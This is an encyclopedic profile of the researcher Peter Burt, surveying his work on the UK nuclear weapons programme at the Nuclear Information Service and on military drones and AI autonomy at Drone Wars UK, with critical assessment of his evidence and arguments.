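# Peter Burt: From the Nuclear Information Service to Drone Wars UK

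## Who is Peter Burt, and where has he worked?

Peter Burt is a British researcher who investigates weapons programmes that the UK government publishes little about. He became known for studying nuclear warheads as director of the Nuclear Information Service (NIS), a small non-profit that researches the UK nuclear weapons programme and favours disarmament. In 2017 he began writing for Drone Wars UK, a small non-governmental organisation that researches and campaigns on armed drones and military technology. There he works on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. In both jobs he has had to contend with the Ministry of Defence (MoD), which runs the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme.

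His nuclear research centred on Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapons system, and on the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds, maintains and dismantles British nuclear warheads. AWE works mainly at two sites in Berkshire, Aldermaston and Burghfield. Aldermaston covers about 750 acres of a former wartime airfield, according to ONR, the civil nuclear regulator. Burghfield is close to Reading, where NIS has its office.

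Neither Burt nor his employers appear to have publicly explained why he moved from warheads to military AI. His signed work does suggest some continuity, because in both 2011 and 2023 he looked at state-funded research and asked what weapons it made possible. Burt (2011), in *Beyond Trident*, treated the laboratories then being built at AWE as evidence about future policy. Ministers justified the laboratories as upkeep for existing warheads, but the laboratories would also allow AWE to design a new one. In the magazine *Peace News* in June 2023, Burt wrote that Drone Wars UK's 2018 study *Off the Leash* had found the MoD funding research into technology that supports autonomous weapons.

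Accidents are another common theme. After a fire in the explosives area at Aldermaston in August 2010, he told the press that "accidents can and do happen" despite extensive precautions, and much of his later writing on nuclear weapons concerns how such precautions fail. All this is an inference from his writing, and he may have changed jobs for some ordinary reason.

### The dates of his career

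Drone Wars UK says that Burt directed the Nuclear Information Service (NIS) for six years before moving, but gives no dates. In November 2007, NIS press releases still named its founder, Di McDonald, as director (Nuclear Information Service, 2007). The earliest firm date for Burt as director is 4 August 2010, when *Fire at Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (Nuclear Information Service, 2010) quoted him in that role and called for an independent inquiry into the fire. He therefore took over at some point in those 33 months.

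Company filings do not narrow this down. Companies House's *Company Overview for NUCLEAR INFORMATION SERVICE (04063238)* lists every officer since the company was formed in August 2000, and Burt is not among them. "Director" was evidently his staff title, while the company's legal directors were its board members.

It is less clear when Burt stopped being director of NIS. Six full years from August 2010 would have ended in August 2016, or earlier if he started before August 2010. NIS published Burt's accident report, *Playing With Fire* (Burt, 2017), in February 2017, so either "six years" is a rounded figure or he gave up the directorship some months before the report came out. By the time David Cullen and Burt summarised its findings for the winter 2018 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, Cullen was research manager at NIS, and the note on contributors described Burt only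 as the report's author. Cullen was director by 2019.

Later in 2017, Drone Wars UK published *Unmanned Warrior*, Burt's report on a naval drone exercise, so he changed employers in or around that year. He remained involved in nuclear issues after he began working on drones, and in 2019 NIS supported him in a legal case, described below, over nuclear safety reports.

He is also a voluntary trustee of the Nuclear Education Trust, a charity that commissions research and funds educational material on nuclear weapons, arms control and defence. Companies House's *Company Overview for THE NUCLEAR EDUCATION TRUST (05530662)* dates his appointment as a director to 11 March 2013, and Charity Commission's *Trustees THE NUCLEAR EDUCATION TRUST* dates his trusteeship to 18 April that year. The charity register still listed him in March 2026. In a recruitment notice that January, the Nuclear Education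 Trust (2026) said the material it funds should include "an appropriately balanced range of viewpoints", which is a different aim from campaigning. The company filing lists him as a self-employed trainer and researcher. If that description dates from 2013, he was probably freelancing alongside his NIS post.

### The Nuclear Information Service

NIS says it aims to create public awareness and promote debate about nuclear weapons and the safety and environmental issues they raise. It also says it wants to contribute to nuclear disarmament, so its research comes from an organisation with a declared position.

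Nuclear Information Service is a very small operation. Its *Annual report 2019* puts its income that year at £57,656, of which £53,000 (92%) came from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Two other trusts gave £3,500 between them and individual donors gave £1,156. Staff costs were £50,498, and the organisation spent about £10,000 more than it received, leaving £31,569 in hand. Burt had left by then, and the budget may have been different in his time, but the accounts give an idea of the organisation's scale. It had one or two salaries, a board and some volunteers, compared with a government programme costing billions. In a June 2023 appeal, Nuclear Information Service (2023) said that it relied entirely on individual donations and charitable grants, and that funding was "always an issue".

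Besides writing reports, the staff briefed parliamentarians in 2019, attended the regulator's forum for non-governmental organisations, and met the emergency planners for Reading and West Berkshire, who would have to deal with an accident at AWE. They also helped the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the best-known British anti-nuclear group, with requests for official documents. Burt's longest study of AWE, Nuclear Information Service's *AWE* (2016), was published in June of that year. Only the organisation's name appears on the title page, but Drone Wars UK identifies Burt as the author.

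### Drone Wars UK and Chris Cole

Chris Cole founded Drone Wars UK in 2010 and still directs it. He is a former vice-chair of Pax Christi, an international Catholic peace organisation, and a trustee of a charity that supports research on the arms trade. Drone Wars UK's staff page, *The Drone Wars Team*, lists him as the only full-time employee. Burt works three days a week as a researcher, and Eleanor Taylor, who has campaigned with the Stop Killer Robots coalition, works three days a week on communications and research.

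Cole covers the use of armed drones, targeted killing and remote warfare. He has submitted evidence on drones to several parliamentary committees, including those on defence, human rights and arms exports, and he usually speaks for the organisation in public. Burt works on AI and autonomy and their part in the future development of drones. The two areas overlap. Cole was the Drone Wars UK guest on *War machines*, a podcast on autonomous systems and drones that the campaign group ForcesWatch recorded in July 2025. Outside contributors, including a postgraduate student at King's College London, also write about AI on the Drone Wars UK website. An unsigned article there on military AI is therefore weak evidence of what Burt thinks.

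Drone Wars UK has a steering committee of campaigners and academics that meets three times a year. It has also had a limited company since December 2021. Companies House's *Company Overview for DRONE WARS UK LTD (13777908)* lists Cole as the company's secretary and four committee members as its directors. Burt holds no office in it. One director, David Webb, a former chair of CND, sat on the board of the Nuclear Education Trust with Burt from 2013 to 2022. Another, Pat Gaffney, used to run the British section of Pax Christi. The British groups that follow nuclear weapons and drones draw on a small number of people who know one another, so agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

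The Drone Wars UK staff page listed Burt in his present post in November 2026. Some of its entries may be out of date, since it gives the number of steering committee members as seven but lists eight. The organisation is still active and published *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* on 1 September 2026. Burt's latest known signed piece is a *Peace News* blog post of 2 September 2024 on the military use of AI in Gaza and Ukraine, and no public appearances by him are known from 2025 or 2026.

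### Getting information about secret programmes

Much of this research consists of fitting together facts that officials have released separately. For the 2011 article on AWE, Burt took the budget from ministers' statements to Parliament and the scale of the building work from AWE's staff newspaper, which compared it to Terminal 5 at Heathrow. Planning permissions showed which buildings were coming. In reply to a parliamentary question, which an MP puts to a minister for an answer on the record, the MoD said that one of them, a laboratory for testing materials under immense pressure, would serve only defence work. By dating the spending, Burt showed that the programme began in 2002, that ministers announced it only in July 2005, and that AWE had by then spent well over £100 million. Sources of this kind are good evidence of what the state is building and what it costs, but much weaker evidence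 of what officials intend to do with it.

Witnesses and memoirs are also sources for older events. Cullen and Burt quote an RAF mechanic who watched specialists seal off part of a base in West Germany after a nuclear bomb fell from a trailer in 1984. They also mention the protesters who were following a warhead convoy when it crashed on an icy lane in 1987.

The most important tool is the Freedom of Information (FoI) request, which obliges a UK public body to release information it holds unless an exemption applies. Documents released this way revealed that the 1987 convoy was carrying six nuclear bombs, with two on each of the lorries involved in the crash. Drone Wars UK also uses FoI requests, and learned from one answer that the RAF had received only nine of the 16 Protector armed drones it had ordered a decade earlier.

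Refusals are common, and researchers have to work around them. When Drone Wars UK asked about Outdragon, an American signal-interception device carried by British drones, the MoD would confirm only that a 2019 contract existed. The organisation learned the rest from maintenance forms that the MoD had put online, possibly by mistake. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* presented a briefing on the software company Palantir and a list of 26 MoD programmes that apply AI to warfare. The MoD would not give details of three of them.

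Burt took one refused request for information as far as a tribunal. In 2017, the MoD stopped releasing the annual reports of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, its internal watchdog. Burt asked for the 2015–16 report and an uncensored copy of a related report by the Defence Safety Authority. The MoD refused, arguing mainly that disclosure would harm the "effective conduct of public affairs".

Someone whose request is refused can ask the department to review the decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, and then appeal to a tribunal. In December 2018, the Commissioner rejected the public-affairs argument but accepted that the national security exemption covered some of the material (ICO, *Ministry of Defence*, 2018). That exemption is qualified, so the department could withhold the material only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public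 interest in release. The Commissioner found that it did, by "a relatively narrow margin", and both sides appealed.

The MoD then dropped the argument it had lost and relied instead on exemptions for national security, defence, international relations and information already in the public domain. In *Skeleton Legal Arguments*, his written case for the hearing that December, Burt (2019) accused the department of bad faith for changing its grounds so late. He pointed out that Parliament could have exempted all nuclear weapons information from the Act but had not. He argued that if parts of the report were already public, the MoD should say exactly where. He also challenged the "mosaic" argument that an adversary could combine harmless fragments of information into something dangerous. Since almost any fact might be part of some mosaic, he asked the tribunal to insist on evidence for the claim,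 the particular passages at issue, and a plausible account of the harm.

The First-tier Tribunal dismissed Burt's appeal and allowed the MoD's, accepting the exemptions for national security, defence and international relations, according to a summary by the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers. The tribunal reached its decision in September 2020, but the pandemic delayed its release until the following summer, Peace News reported. *Ministry of Defence;Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021) is dated 2 July 2021. It is difficult to judge from outside how much the decision counts against Burt's reasoning, because the MoD gave much of its evidence in closed session, where he could not hear or answer it. But the judges did hear it, and they were not persuaded that the public should see the reports.

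The appeal still led the MoD to release four pages of the disputed report shortly before the hearing. The Scottish investigative news outlet The Ferret used these in *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report* to show that the safety regulator had been too short of staff to complete all its "essential tasks". The previous year's report had called the lack of skilled staff the main threat to nuclear safety, according to The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*, so the four pages were evidence that the shortage affected the regulator too.

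Cole had a similar experience. He took his own FoI dispute with the MoD to the tribunal and argued it in person against the department's barrister in March 2022. The First-tier Tribunal (2023) dismissed his appeal almost fifteen months later.

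## What did his research on Britain's nuclear weapons find?

Burt's main work on nuclear weapons is an article and a long report on AWE, followed by a history of British nuclear accidents. The AWE studies cover what the government was paying for and what else the sites could do.

### The new laboratories and the test ban

Burt argued in his 2011 article that AWE's new laboratories would help Britain to "sidestep" the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions and which Britain ratified in 1998. British scientists had previously learned how warheads behave by exploding them underground in Nevada, and the new laboratories would supply some of the same information by other means. Lasers at Orion, a £183 million facility, heat materials to the temperatures of a thermonuclear explosion. In hydrodynamics research, conventional explosives put warhead materials under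 such pressure that solids flow like liquids, and X-ray machines record the result. AWE uses data from such experiments in computer models of an exploding warhead.

The laboratories could therefore help with a new warhead as well as maintain the old ones, but Burt wanted the government to keep the existing design and rule out any improvement in its performance. Engineers would regularly take warheads apart, check each part and replace worn ones with identical ones, as American engineers had done during the Cold War. A new design would cost £2–3 billion, and nobody could validate it without breaking the treaty.

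Burt went too far when he described some of the facilities as "intended to cheat" the treaty, which bans explosions but not laboratory experiments or computer modelling. His argument is also in tension with itself, because if nobody can trust a new design without exploding it, the laboratories are only a partial way round the ban. A fairer conclusion would be that they make a new warhead easier to develop but leave its designers less sure it will work than their predecessors were.

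He also expected the government to scale back Project Hydrus, AWE's planned hydrodynamics laboratory, because Britain had just agreed to share one with France. The government cancelled Hydrus in November 2010, at about the time he was writing, and the MoD wrote off £117.7 million.

### Spending and the upgraded warhead

The 2016 report by Nuclear Information Service lists Burt, by then the organisation's research manager, as the contact for comments. It compiles spending figures from parliamentary answers and an FoI response. The MoD's annual spending on AWE rose from £311 million in 2000–01 to roughly £1 billion from 2010–11 onwards, of which about 40% went on buildings and equipment. Spending for the 25 years to 2024–25 totalled £20.5 billion, including planned spending after 2012–13. The two most expensive projects were a £734 million plant for assembling and dismantling warheads at Burghfield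 and a £634 million plant for uranium components at Aldermaston. By 2015 newspapers were reporting that both were late and over budget.

The report also drew on scattered documents to describe the Mark 4A, a Trident warhead upgrade that ministers had never formally announced to Parliament. The MoD had listed the upgrade among the aims of its investment programme, and an American weapons laboratory had announced a trial for the British version in 2011. A 2014 letter appointing the MoD official in charge listed starting production among his duties, and his term was due to end in 2018. When MPs asked what the upgrade would cost, ministers once cited national security and another time said they could not separate the cost from AWE's other spending.

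This is strong evidence that the upgrade existed, but there was less evidence of what it would do. The MoD confirmed only that it was replacing the arming, fuzing and firing system, which triggers the warhead and controls the height at which it explodes, because the old one was becoming obsolete. Nuclear Information Service inferred the other effects, including better accuracy and a bigger explosion, from the equivalent American programme. The main text describes the bigger explosion as likely, while the summary of key findings presents it as fact.

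Nuclear Information Service thought Parliament had shown little interest in any of this. It called for an inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee, annual reviews by the National Audit Office, publication of the Mark 4A's cost and timetable, and a parliamentary debate before any decision on a new warhead.

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, supported greater openness in his foreword. He pointed out that Britain has no equivalent of the Jason group, a panel of leading academics who independently assess secret military science in the United States.

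### Could AWE switch to civilian work?

Rees also wrote that concern for jobs should not influence the decision on Trident. AWE then employed 4,920 people, with another 890 contractors on its sites, and estimated that it contributed £475 million a year to the local economy. The second half of the report considers what would happen to these workers under four possible futures.

Under "business as usual", AWE would maintain the Trident warhead and develop a new one if necessary. "AWE lite" would do less warhead work and more defence and nuclear work of other kinds. The last two options would follow the cancellation of Trident. A "post-nuclear" AWE would move into civilian technology, while under "wind down" the government would gradually run down the sites.

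The report sets out a plan for the post-nuclear option. AWE would first dismantle the remaining warheads, which would take seven to eleven years at the rate it dismantled older types, or possibly as little as four. The government would keep control of the contaminated areas, and the rest of each site would become a science campus. A public research council would take over the Orion laser and the supercomputers. AWE's experts on verifying disarmament would stay in government, while a commercial division would in time split into separate companies working in fields such as materials science and precision manufacturing.

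The report offers Harwell and Porton Down as models. Harwell, a former atomic research centre in Oxfordshire, had become a campus for about 200 research organisations and companies, although part of it was still a licensed nuclear site awaiting clean-up. Porton Down, once the centre of British work on chemical and biological weapons, is a less convincing precedent. It had a small science park, but it also housed the headquarters of the MoD's science laboratory, which meant that much of the site had moved from one kind of government defence work to another.

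Nuclear Information Service acknowledged the risks. AWE was used to serving a single customer on generous terms and might struggle in a competitive market. Secrecy rules would restrict which technologies it could sell and which foreign partners it could work with, and some staff had skills with no obvious civilian use. Protecting jobs also conflicted with making disarmament permanent, because the easiest new work to find would be in defence and nuclear energy, and keeping the experts together in those fields would make it easier for a later government to restart the weapons programme.

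The plan's weakest point is the number of jobs. Nuclear Information Service argued that dismantling and clean-up would protect employment for decades, and under its timetable the last part of Aldermaston would become available for other uses in about 2100. But only 78 AWE staff and 209 contractors were working on decommissioning in 2016, and even a much larger clean-up would probably have employed only a fraction of the workforce. The rest would have depended on the new companies for work, and the report does not estimate how many people these would employ. It does make a reasonable case that AWE's scientists and engineers could find work elsewhere, because the Thames Valley was close to full employment and short of people with their skills.

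### The accident record

In *Playing With Fire*, Burt identified 110 accidents, near misses and dangerous occurrences over 65 years. He started with two official sources: a 1992 safety review by Sir Ronald Oxburgh, then the MoD's chief scientific adviser, and the only list of nuclear weapons accidents the MoD has ever published. The MoD released that list in 2003 after a six-year campaign by the *Guardian* and an order from the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Burt added parliamentary answers, inquiry reports released under FoI, press coverage, other researchers' work, and accounts by witnesses and whistleblowers.

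| Type of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 14 | Fire at the Windscale reactor, 1957 |
| Road transport | 22 | Warhead lorry overturns in Wiltshire, 1987 |
| Storage and handling | 8 | Bomb falls from a trailer in West Germany, 1984 |
| Submarines, ships and aircraft | 45 | British and French submarines collide, 2009 |
| Security | 21 | Protesters enter a submarine's control room, 1988 |

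He separately counted 17 incidents involving American forces. In one, in 1956, a US bomber crashed into a store holding three atomic bombs at Lakenheath in Suffolk.

*UK Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a copy of the 2003 list on the website of Nukewatch, a network that tracks warhead convoys, shows that the MoD classed only seven events as accidents. The official definition required damage or suspected damage to a weapon, together with some danger to life, property or nuclear safety. Burt also included factory accidents, security breaches and mishaps to ships that could carry nuclear weapons. Much of the gap between seven and 110 therefore comes from what each side counted, and is not in itself evidence of a cover-up.

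In *The history of accidents in the UK’s nuclear weapons programme*, Cullen and Burt (2018) counted 27 fires, eight explosions, 12 cases of damage to a nuclear weapon and seven cases with some risk of an unintended nuclear detonation. Seven workers had died in industrial accidents at Aldermaston, none since 1986, and Cullen and Burt cited an estimate of about 100 cancer deaths from the Windscale fire.

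### The Wiltshire lorry accident

Burt's research added detail to the official account of an accident in Wiltshire on 10 January 1987. Four lorries were taking nuclear bombs from Portsmouth to a naval depot at Dean Hill. On a narrow, icy lane near the village of West Dean, an oncoming car stopped to let them pass. Two lorries got by, but the third slid onto the verge, which gave way and tipped it onto its side in a field. The fourth braked and stopped with its front wheels off the road. Protesters got within 50 metres of the overturned lorry before armed soldiers stopped them. Recovering it took 18 hours and a 50-ton crane. Specialists then inspected the four bombs on the two lorries in the accident and judged them safe to move and store.

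The MoD correctly stated in its 2003 entry that the bombs were undamaged. It added that the crew had followed all the relevant orders and that an RAF inquiry had blamed nobody. The entry leaves out testimony that Burt found in the inquiry's report from the officer in charge of policing at Dean Hill, who said that the road was prone to ice and that the council was notorious for not gritting minor roads. Nobody had told him which route the convoy would take, and he had never known one to use that road. The inquiry recommended new surveys of the country roads that convoys used.

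### Why accidents keep happening

Burt drew partly on normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly linked, however careful the operators are. Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight links allow trouble to spread before anyone can step in. Scott Sagan, whose 1993 book on nuclear weapons accidents Burt cites, compared this theory with a more hopeful one, which holds that good training, back-up systems and a strong safety culture can make dangerous operations highly reliable.

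The West Dean accident is a poor example of one that nobody could have foreseen, though Burt used it as one. Ice on a country lane is an ordinary hazard, and a telephone call to Dean Hill might have kept the convoy off that road. Burt also wrote that few of the accidents in his report were unavoidable. He could still be right that accidents will continue, because an organisation that can prevent any particular accident may not be able to prevent all of them for decades. But the reasons to expect more accidents are worn equipment, staff shortages and human error, and the conclusion hardly needs Perrow's theory.

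He had better evidence for his claim that operational needs "consistently trump safety". In December 1987, staff at Coulport, the Scottish depot for submarine warheads, had to replace a missile on HMS Repulse at short notice. The usual crane was out of service, so they used an older one that was overdue for maintenance and had two major safety features that did not work. As they secured the replacement missile to its trailer, it rose without warning, lifted the back of the vehicle and hit the trailer's supports. The inquiry criticised the "excessive pressure" on staff to make the exchange. In its 2003 list, the MoD attributed the accident to a crane driver's error after a defect developed, and did not mention the pressure.

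"Consistently" is still too strong, because a list of accidents leaves out the occasions when someone put safety first and there was no accident. The 2016 AWE report includes one such case. In 2012, inspectors found corroded steel columns in Aldermaston's main uranium building. Routine production there stopped after the civil regulator, ONR, concluded that it could no longer be justified. This supports Burt's argument for outside regulation.

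Burt made three recommendations. He wanted ONR to take over from the MoD's internal safety regulator, which had no meaningful power to punish failures, and noted that safety at AWE had improved dramatically after it came under the civil licensing system in 1997. He also wanted regulators to publish a quarterly report on every military nuclear accident rated one or higher on the international scale, which runs from zero to seven. Both proposals follow closely from his evidence. The third, that Britain should support an international ban on nuclear weapons, needs a further argument. Abolishing the weapons would end the risk of accidents with them, but anyone who believes that they prevent wars would want to weigh that benefit too, and evidence about accidents isn't enough to decide whether a ban is justified.

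### How much risk does the record show?

The MoD's standard reply is that no accident involving "Defence Nuclear Material" in the UK has released radioactive material into the environment, or "come anywhere near leading to" a release. Burt quoted this from a 2014 MoD guide for local authorities and emergency services, and predicted that the department would say the same about his report. The claim depends on a narrow definition of "Defence Nuclear Material", because the Windscale fire spread radioactivity from a reactor that was making material for bombs. No warhead convoy accident appears to have caused a release, and Burt accepted this, but whether any came near to causing one is a matter of judgement.

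Burt acknowledged that his report was not a rigorous quantitative analysis. The total of 110 counts a protester in a control room the same as a reactor fire. Even an alarming event may have carried little nuclear danger. A study by the think tank Chatham House, cited in openDemocracy's column *Nuclear weapons*, found very little risk of a nuclear detonation in the 2009 submarine collision.

The list also has no measure of exposure, such as the miles convoys drove or the days submarines spent at sea. Readers therefore cannot use it to calculate an accident rate, estimate the chance of a disaster next year or tell whether that chance is rising. Burt recorded many road incidents from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, which could reflect a higher accident rate, but convoys were also travelling far more often then and campaigners had begun to follow them. The list does establish that certain kinds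 of failure have happened, often more than once, and that the official summaries left out important causes.

The lack of a disaster is weak evidence too. If the risk had been the same every year, 65 years without a serious release from a warhead would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of such a release of up to about 4.5%. The true figure may be far lower, but that can't be established from the MoD's record alone, without evidence about how the safeguards work.

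### What has happened since

In 2016 AWE was run by a private consortium in which the American arms company Lockheed Martin held 51%. The MoD took direct control in July 2021, and ONR now lists the department as AWE's parent body. This removed the contractors that Nuclear Information Service had feared might obstruct a move to civilian work. It also gave the MoD a more direct interest in the sites' performance, which strengthens the case for an outside regulator.

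Safety at Aldermaston seems to have improved. In 2016 the site was in its third year of "enhanced" attention from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now rates it "Routine". ONR's *AWE Burghfield* gives Burghfield the same rating. The ratings don't cover the convoys or submarines that account for most of Burt's list.

The weapons programme has grown since the 2016 report. The report forecast a decision on a new warhead by about 2019, and the government announced its decision in February 2020. A year later, the government dropped its plan to cut the stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260. In its June 2025 Strategic Defence Review, it promised £15 billion for the warhead programme over the current Parliament. Per year, that is about three times the spending Nuclear Information Service had reported, without adjusting for inflation.

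The United Nations adopted the ban treaty in July 2017 and it came into force in January 2021, but Britain boycotted the negotiations and has not signed. Burt seems to have continued to play a small part in the debate. *The Future for UK Defence, Diplomacy and Disarmament* (Street, 2024), a report for the Nuclear Education Trust, lists a Peter Burt on its editorial team, almost certainly the charity's trustee of that name.

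## What did he find about British military drones and AI?

Burt's earliest known study for Drone Wars UK, *Unmanned Warrior* (2017), examined a naval exercise off the west coast of Scotland in October 2016. Over two weeks, more than 40 companies, universities and government bodies demonstrated uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The study drew mainly on the MoD's report on the exercise, which the department had published in response to an FoI request.

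The MoD judged the exercise "highly successful". The drones surveyed more than 5,000 square kilometres of ocean and took part in the first direct comparison of uncrewed and crewed mine-hunting. But two small aircraft ended up in the sea, another did not follow the correct procedure after losing its control link, and some lithium batteries caught fire. Burt thought much of the exercise was publicity. The organisers hosted over 150 VIPs, and an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, called the exercise a "sales pitch".

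The most useful finding was that the MoD did not expect drones to reduce the Navy's staffing needs in the short term. Sailors would need retraining, because they would spend less time carrying out operations and more time monitoring machines and processing data.

In *The Next Wave*, a longer report on naval drones, Burt (2024) explained why autonomy is especially attractive under water. Even very low frequency radio waves reach only about 20 metres down, and sound signals are slow and carry little data, so a submerged drone often cannot wait for instructions.

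### How a drone could become an autonomous weapon

His main work on the subject is *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a report on aerial drones. *Off the Leash* uses the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition depends on a few "critical functions", such as identifying a target and firing at it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person still chooses the target and decides to fire.

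Burt argued that drones can acquire autonomy one function at a time. Engineers can separately improve a drone's airframe, sensors, computers, communications and, if it has them, weapons. A software update might let a remotely piloted aircraft fly itself. Engineers might later add better target recognition, or arm a drone that had carried only cameras. The American Predator started as a reconnaissance aircraft and became an armed one. A government could therefore develop nearly all the capabilities of an autonomous weapon without deciding to build one.

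He divided the necessary technology into "building blocks", using a classification by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Building block | What it covers | State of the technology in 2018, according to Burt |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigation, take-off, landing, avoiding collisions | Autopilots could fly airliners in many situations |
| Health management | Finding faults, managing power, self-repair | Self-repair was still only a concept |
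| Interoperability | Working with other machines or with people | Simple swarm experiments, one of them with 103 small American drones |
| Intelligence | Collecting and analysing data | Good sensors, but rudimentary analysis on board |
| Use of force | Finding, identifying and tracking targets, and firing | Software could recognise large or distinctive objects, such as tanks, in uncluttered surroundings |

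The laws of war also require an attacker to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Burt found it hard to see how a computer could do this in the foreseeable future. He noted that American forces already used software, nicknamed "Bugsplat", that cut the time to estimate the damage around a target from hours or days to less than 30 minutes. Some military lawyers thought an autonomous weapon could make the same estimate. But estimating how many civilians an attack might kill is different from deciding whether the target is worth those deaths.

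The step-by-step argument has one gap, because someone would still have to decide to let the finished machine fire without a person's approval, even if that meant only changing the rules of engagement. Burt's account does explain why that decision could come late, after the government had spent the money, and attract little attention.

### Who was doing the research

Burt surveyed British research using Freedom of Information requests, official publications, company publicity and the trade press. He called the result a "peep behind the curtain" and expected he had missed a good deal.

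The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), part of the MoD, spent about £14.4 million on uncrewed aircraft in 2015–16. More than three-quarters of this went to outside contractors. DSTL spent another £25.2 million on sensors for drones and other equipment. In one DSTL programme, led by the arms company BAE Systems, researchers worked on a way for a high-flying drone to find a target and pass it to a smaller drone below. Others designed software that would let one operator run four swarm missions at once, with an on-screen assistant to point out anything unexpected.

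He gave equal weight to software that sorts intelligence. In the United States, Project Maven was training algorithms to recognise people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The algorithms' accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% within a week of first being used in the field. At RAF Wyton in Cambridgeshire, British analysts were testing a system that searched large amounts of data for anomalies and was meant to predict events.

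Civilian companies were investing far more in AI than armed forces were, so Burt expected much of the technology to come from fields such as driverless cars and internet services. Among arms companies, the MoD seemed to favour BAE Systems, QinetiQ and Thales.

For the academic part of the survey, he asked twelve universities what research the MoD or those three companies had funded in particular departments since January 2015. Seven reported relevant projects, four reported none in those departments, and Oxford had not fully replied by the time he finished. The projects with a stated value total about £3.0 million, of which Imperial College accounts for £1.4 million. Imperial withheld the titles of three projects, together worth £1.13 million, because DSTL considered them sensitive.

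Burt warned that some of the projects might have nothing to do with drones or autonomy. The University of Liverpool's £346,000 study of the airflow around a new frigate may be one of them. The survey is good evidence that these departments were receiving military money, but it is hard to tell from a project's title and funding what the researchers were building.

### The Taranis drone

The most advanced aircraft in the report was Taranis, an experimental stealth drone that BAE Systems built with the MoD. It had cost over £200 million since 2006, with the MoD and industry each paying half, and had flown trials at Woomera, Australia. BAE intended it as a test aircraft and had no plans to produce it.

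The Taranis drone could fly in three ways. It could follow a set route, as an airliner does on autopilot. A pilot could take over by remote control if something went wrong. In autonomous mode, it plotted its own course within set boundaries and searched for a target. BAE's lead flight-test engineer said in 2016 that "it does think for itself".

Burt went further and wrote that Taranis "appears to have the capacity" to attack targets autonomously, but his evidence for this was weaker. BAE's publicity material described the aircraft finding targets and sending them to human commanders for verification. The company's programme manager told a newspaper that people would very probably continue to make targeting decisions, but that the rules "could change", and BAE was allowing for a possible future requirement for autonomous strikes. Planning for that possibility does not establish that Taranis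 could carry out such an attack, and none of the trials Burt described included one.

### Four risks

Burt described four dangers of autonomous armed drones, one of which was unpredictable behaviour. Engineers often cannot explain how a machine-learning system reached a decision, and the system may fail in situations its training data did not cover. The scarcity of military training data made mistakes more likely. He gave the example of stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and prices collapsed before anyone could step in. Armed drones reacting to one another in a crisis could start or escalate a conflict in the same way.

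He also feared that commanders would lose control of drones. An enemy might jam a drone's communications, hack its software or feed it false information. Vulnerable communications are one of the main reasons for making a drone autonomous. A drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam, but also harder to call back if someone has tampered with it.

Burt had already applied Charles Perrow's normal accident theory to nuclear weapons. He argued that autonomous weapons are also complex enough for the theory to apply, so better design could make accidents rarer but not rule them out.

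His best example comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when an American Patriot air defence battery shot down an RAF Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as a missile, the equipment that should have identified it as friendly did not work, and the operator accepted the error and approved the launch. This accident fits Perrow's theory much better than the one in which a lorry slid off an icy lane in Wiltshire.

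The other examples fit less well. In South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise and killed nine soldiers, but Burt did not identify any unexpected combination of faults. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing and using a civilian frequency, but the crew decided it was a fighter diving to attack. Burt accepted that human supervision can add to the danger, especially when operators are under stress or poorly trained.

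Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, so it cannot show that autonomous drones would have more of them than piloted aircraft. Burt's stronger point was that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could do a great deal of damage before anyone could stop it.

The last danger was misuse. Armed forces might introduce a weapon for use at sea or in unpopulated areas and later use it in towns. Soldiers under pressure might switch off its safety features. Burt pointed out that governments had at first objected on ethical grounds to aerial bombing, submarine attacks and atomic weapons, but had later used all three.

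### Did the MoD intend to build autonomous weapons?

The press presented the report as an exposé. The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals* and The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* both included the MoD's reply that it had "no intent" to develop weapons "that operate entirely without human input" and that its weapons would always be under human control.

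The headlines claimed more than Burt had. He told The Independent that the MoD, companies and universities were working on "the underpinning technology", and wrote in his report that truly autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The MoD denied planning to build such weapons but did not dispute that it was funding the research.

In places, however, Burt treated the research as evidence against the MoD's denial. He wrote that the department was "far from having 'no intention'" to develop autonomous weapons, because it was funding work that would contribute to them. This inference is weak because a government that only wanted better drones under human control would have funded nearly all the same work on navigation, sensors and swarms. Burt did not find a written requirement for a weapon that could attack without approval, or a contract to build one, either of which would have been better evidence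 of intent.

He also cited what he called endorsements of autonomous weapons by senior officers. A rear admiral had said the Navy would "embrace autonomy as the future", which could refer to mine-hunting boats as easily as weapons. General Sir Richard Barrons, who had recently retired, said the temptation to acquire autonomous weapons would be "terrific" because they would be cheaper and more effective. This was mainly a prediction, although a worrying one from a former senior commander.

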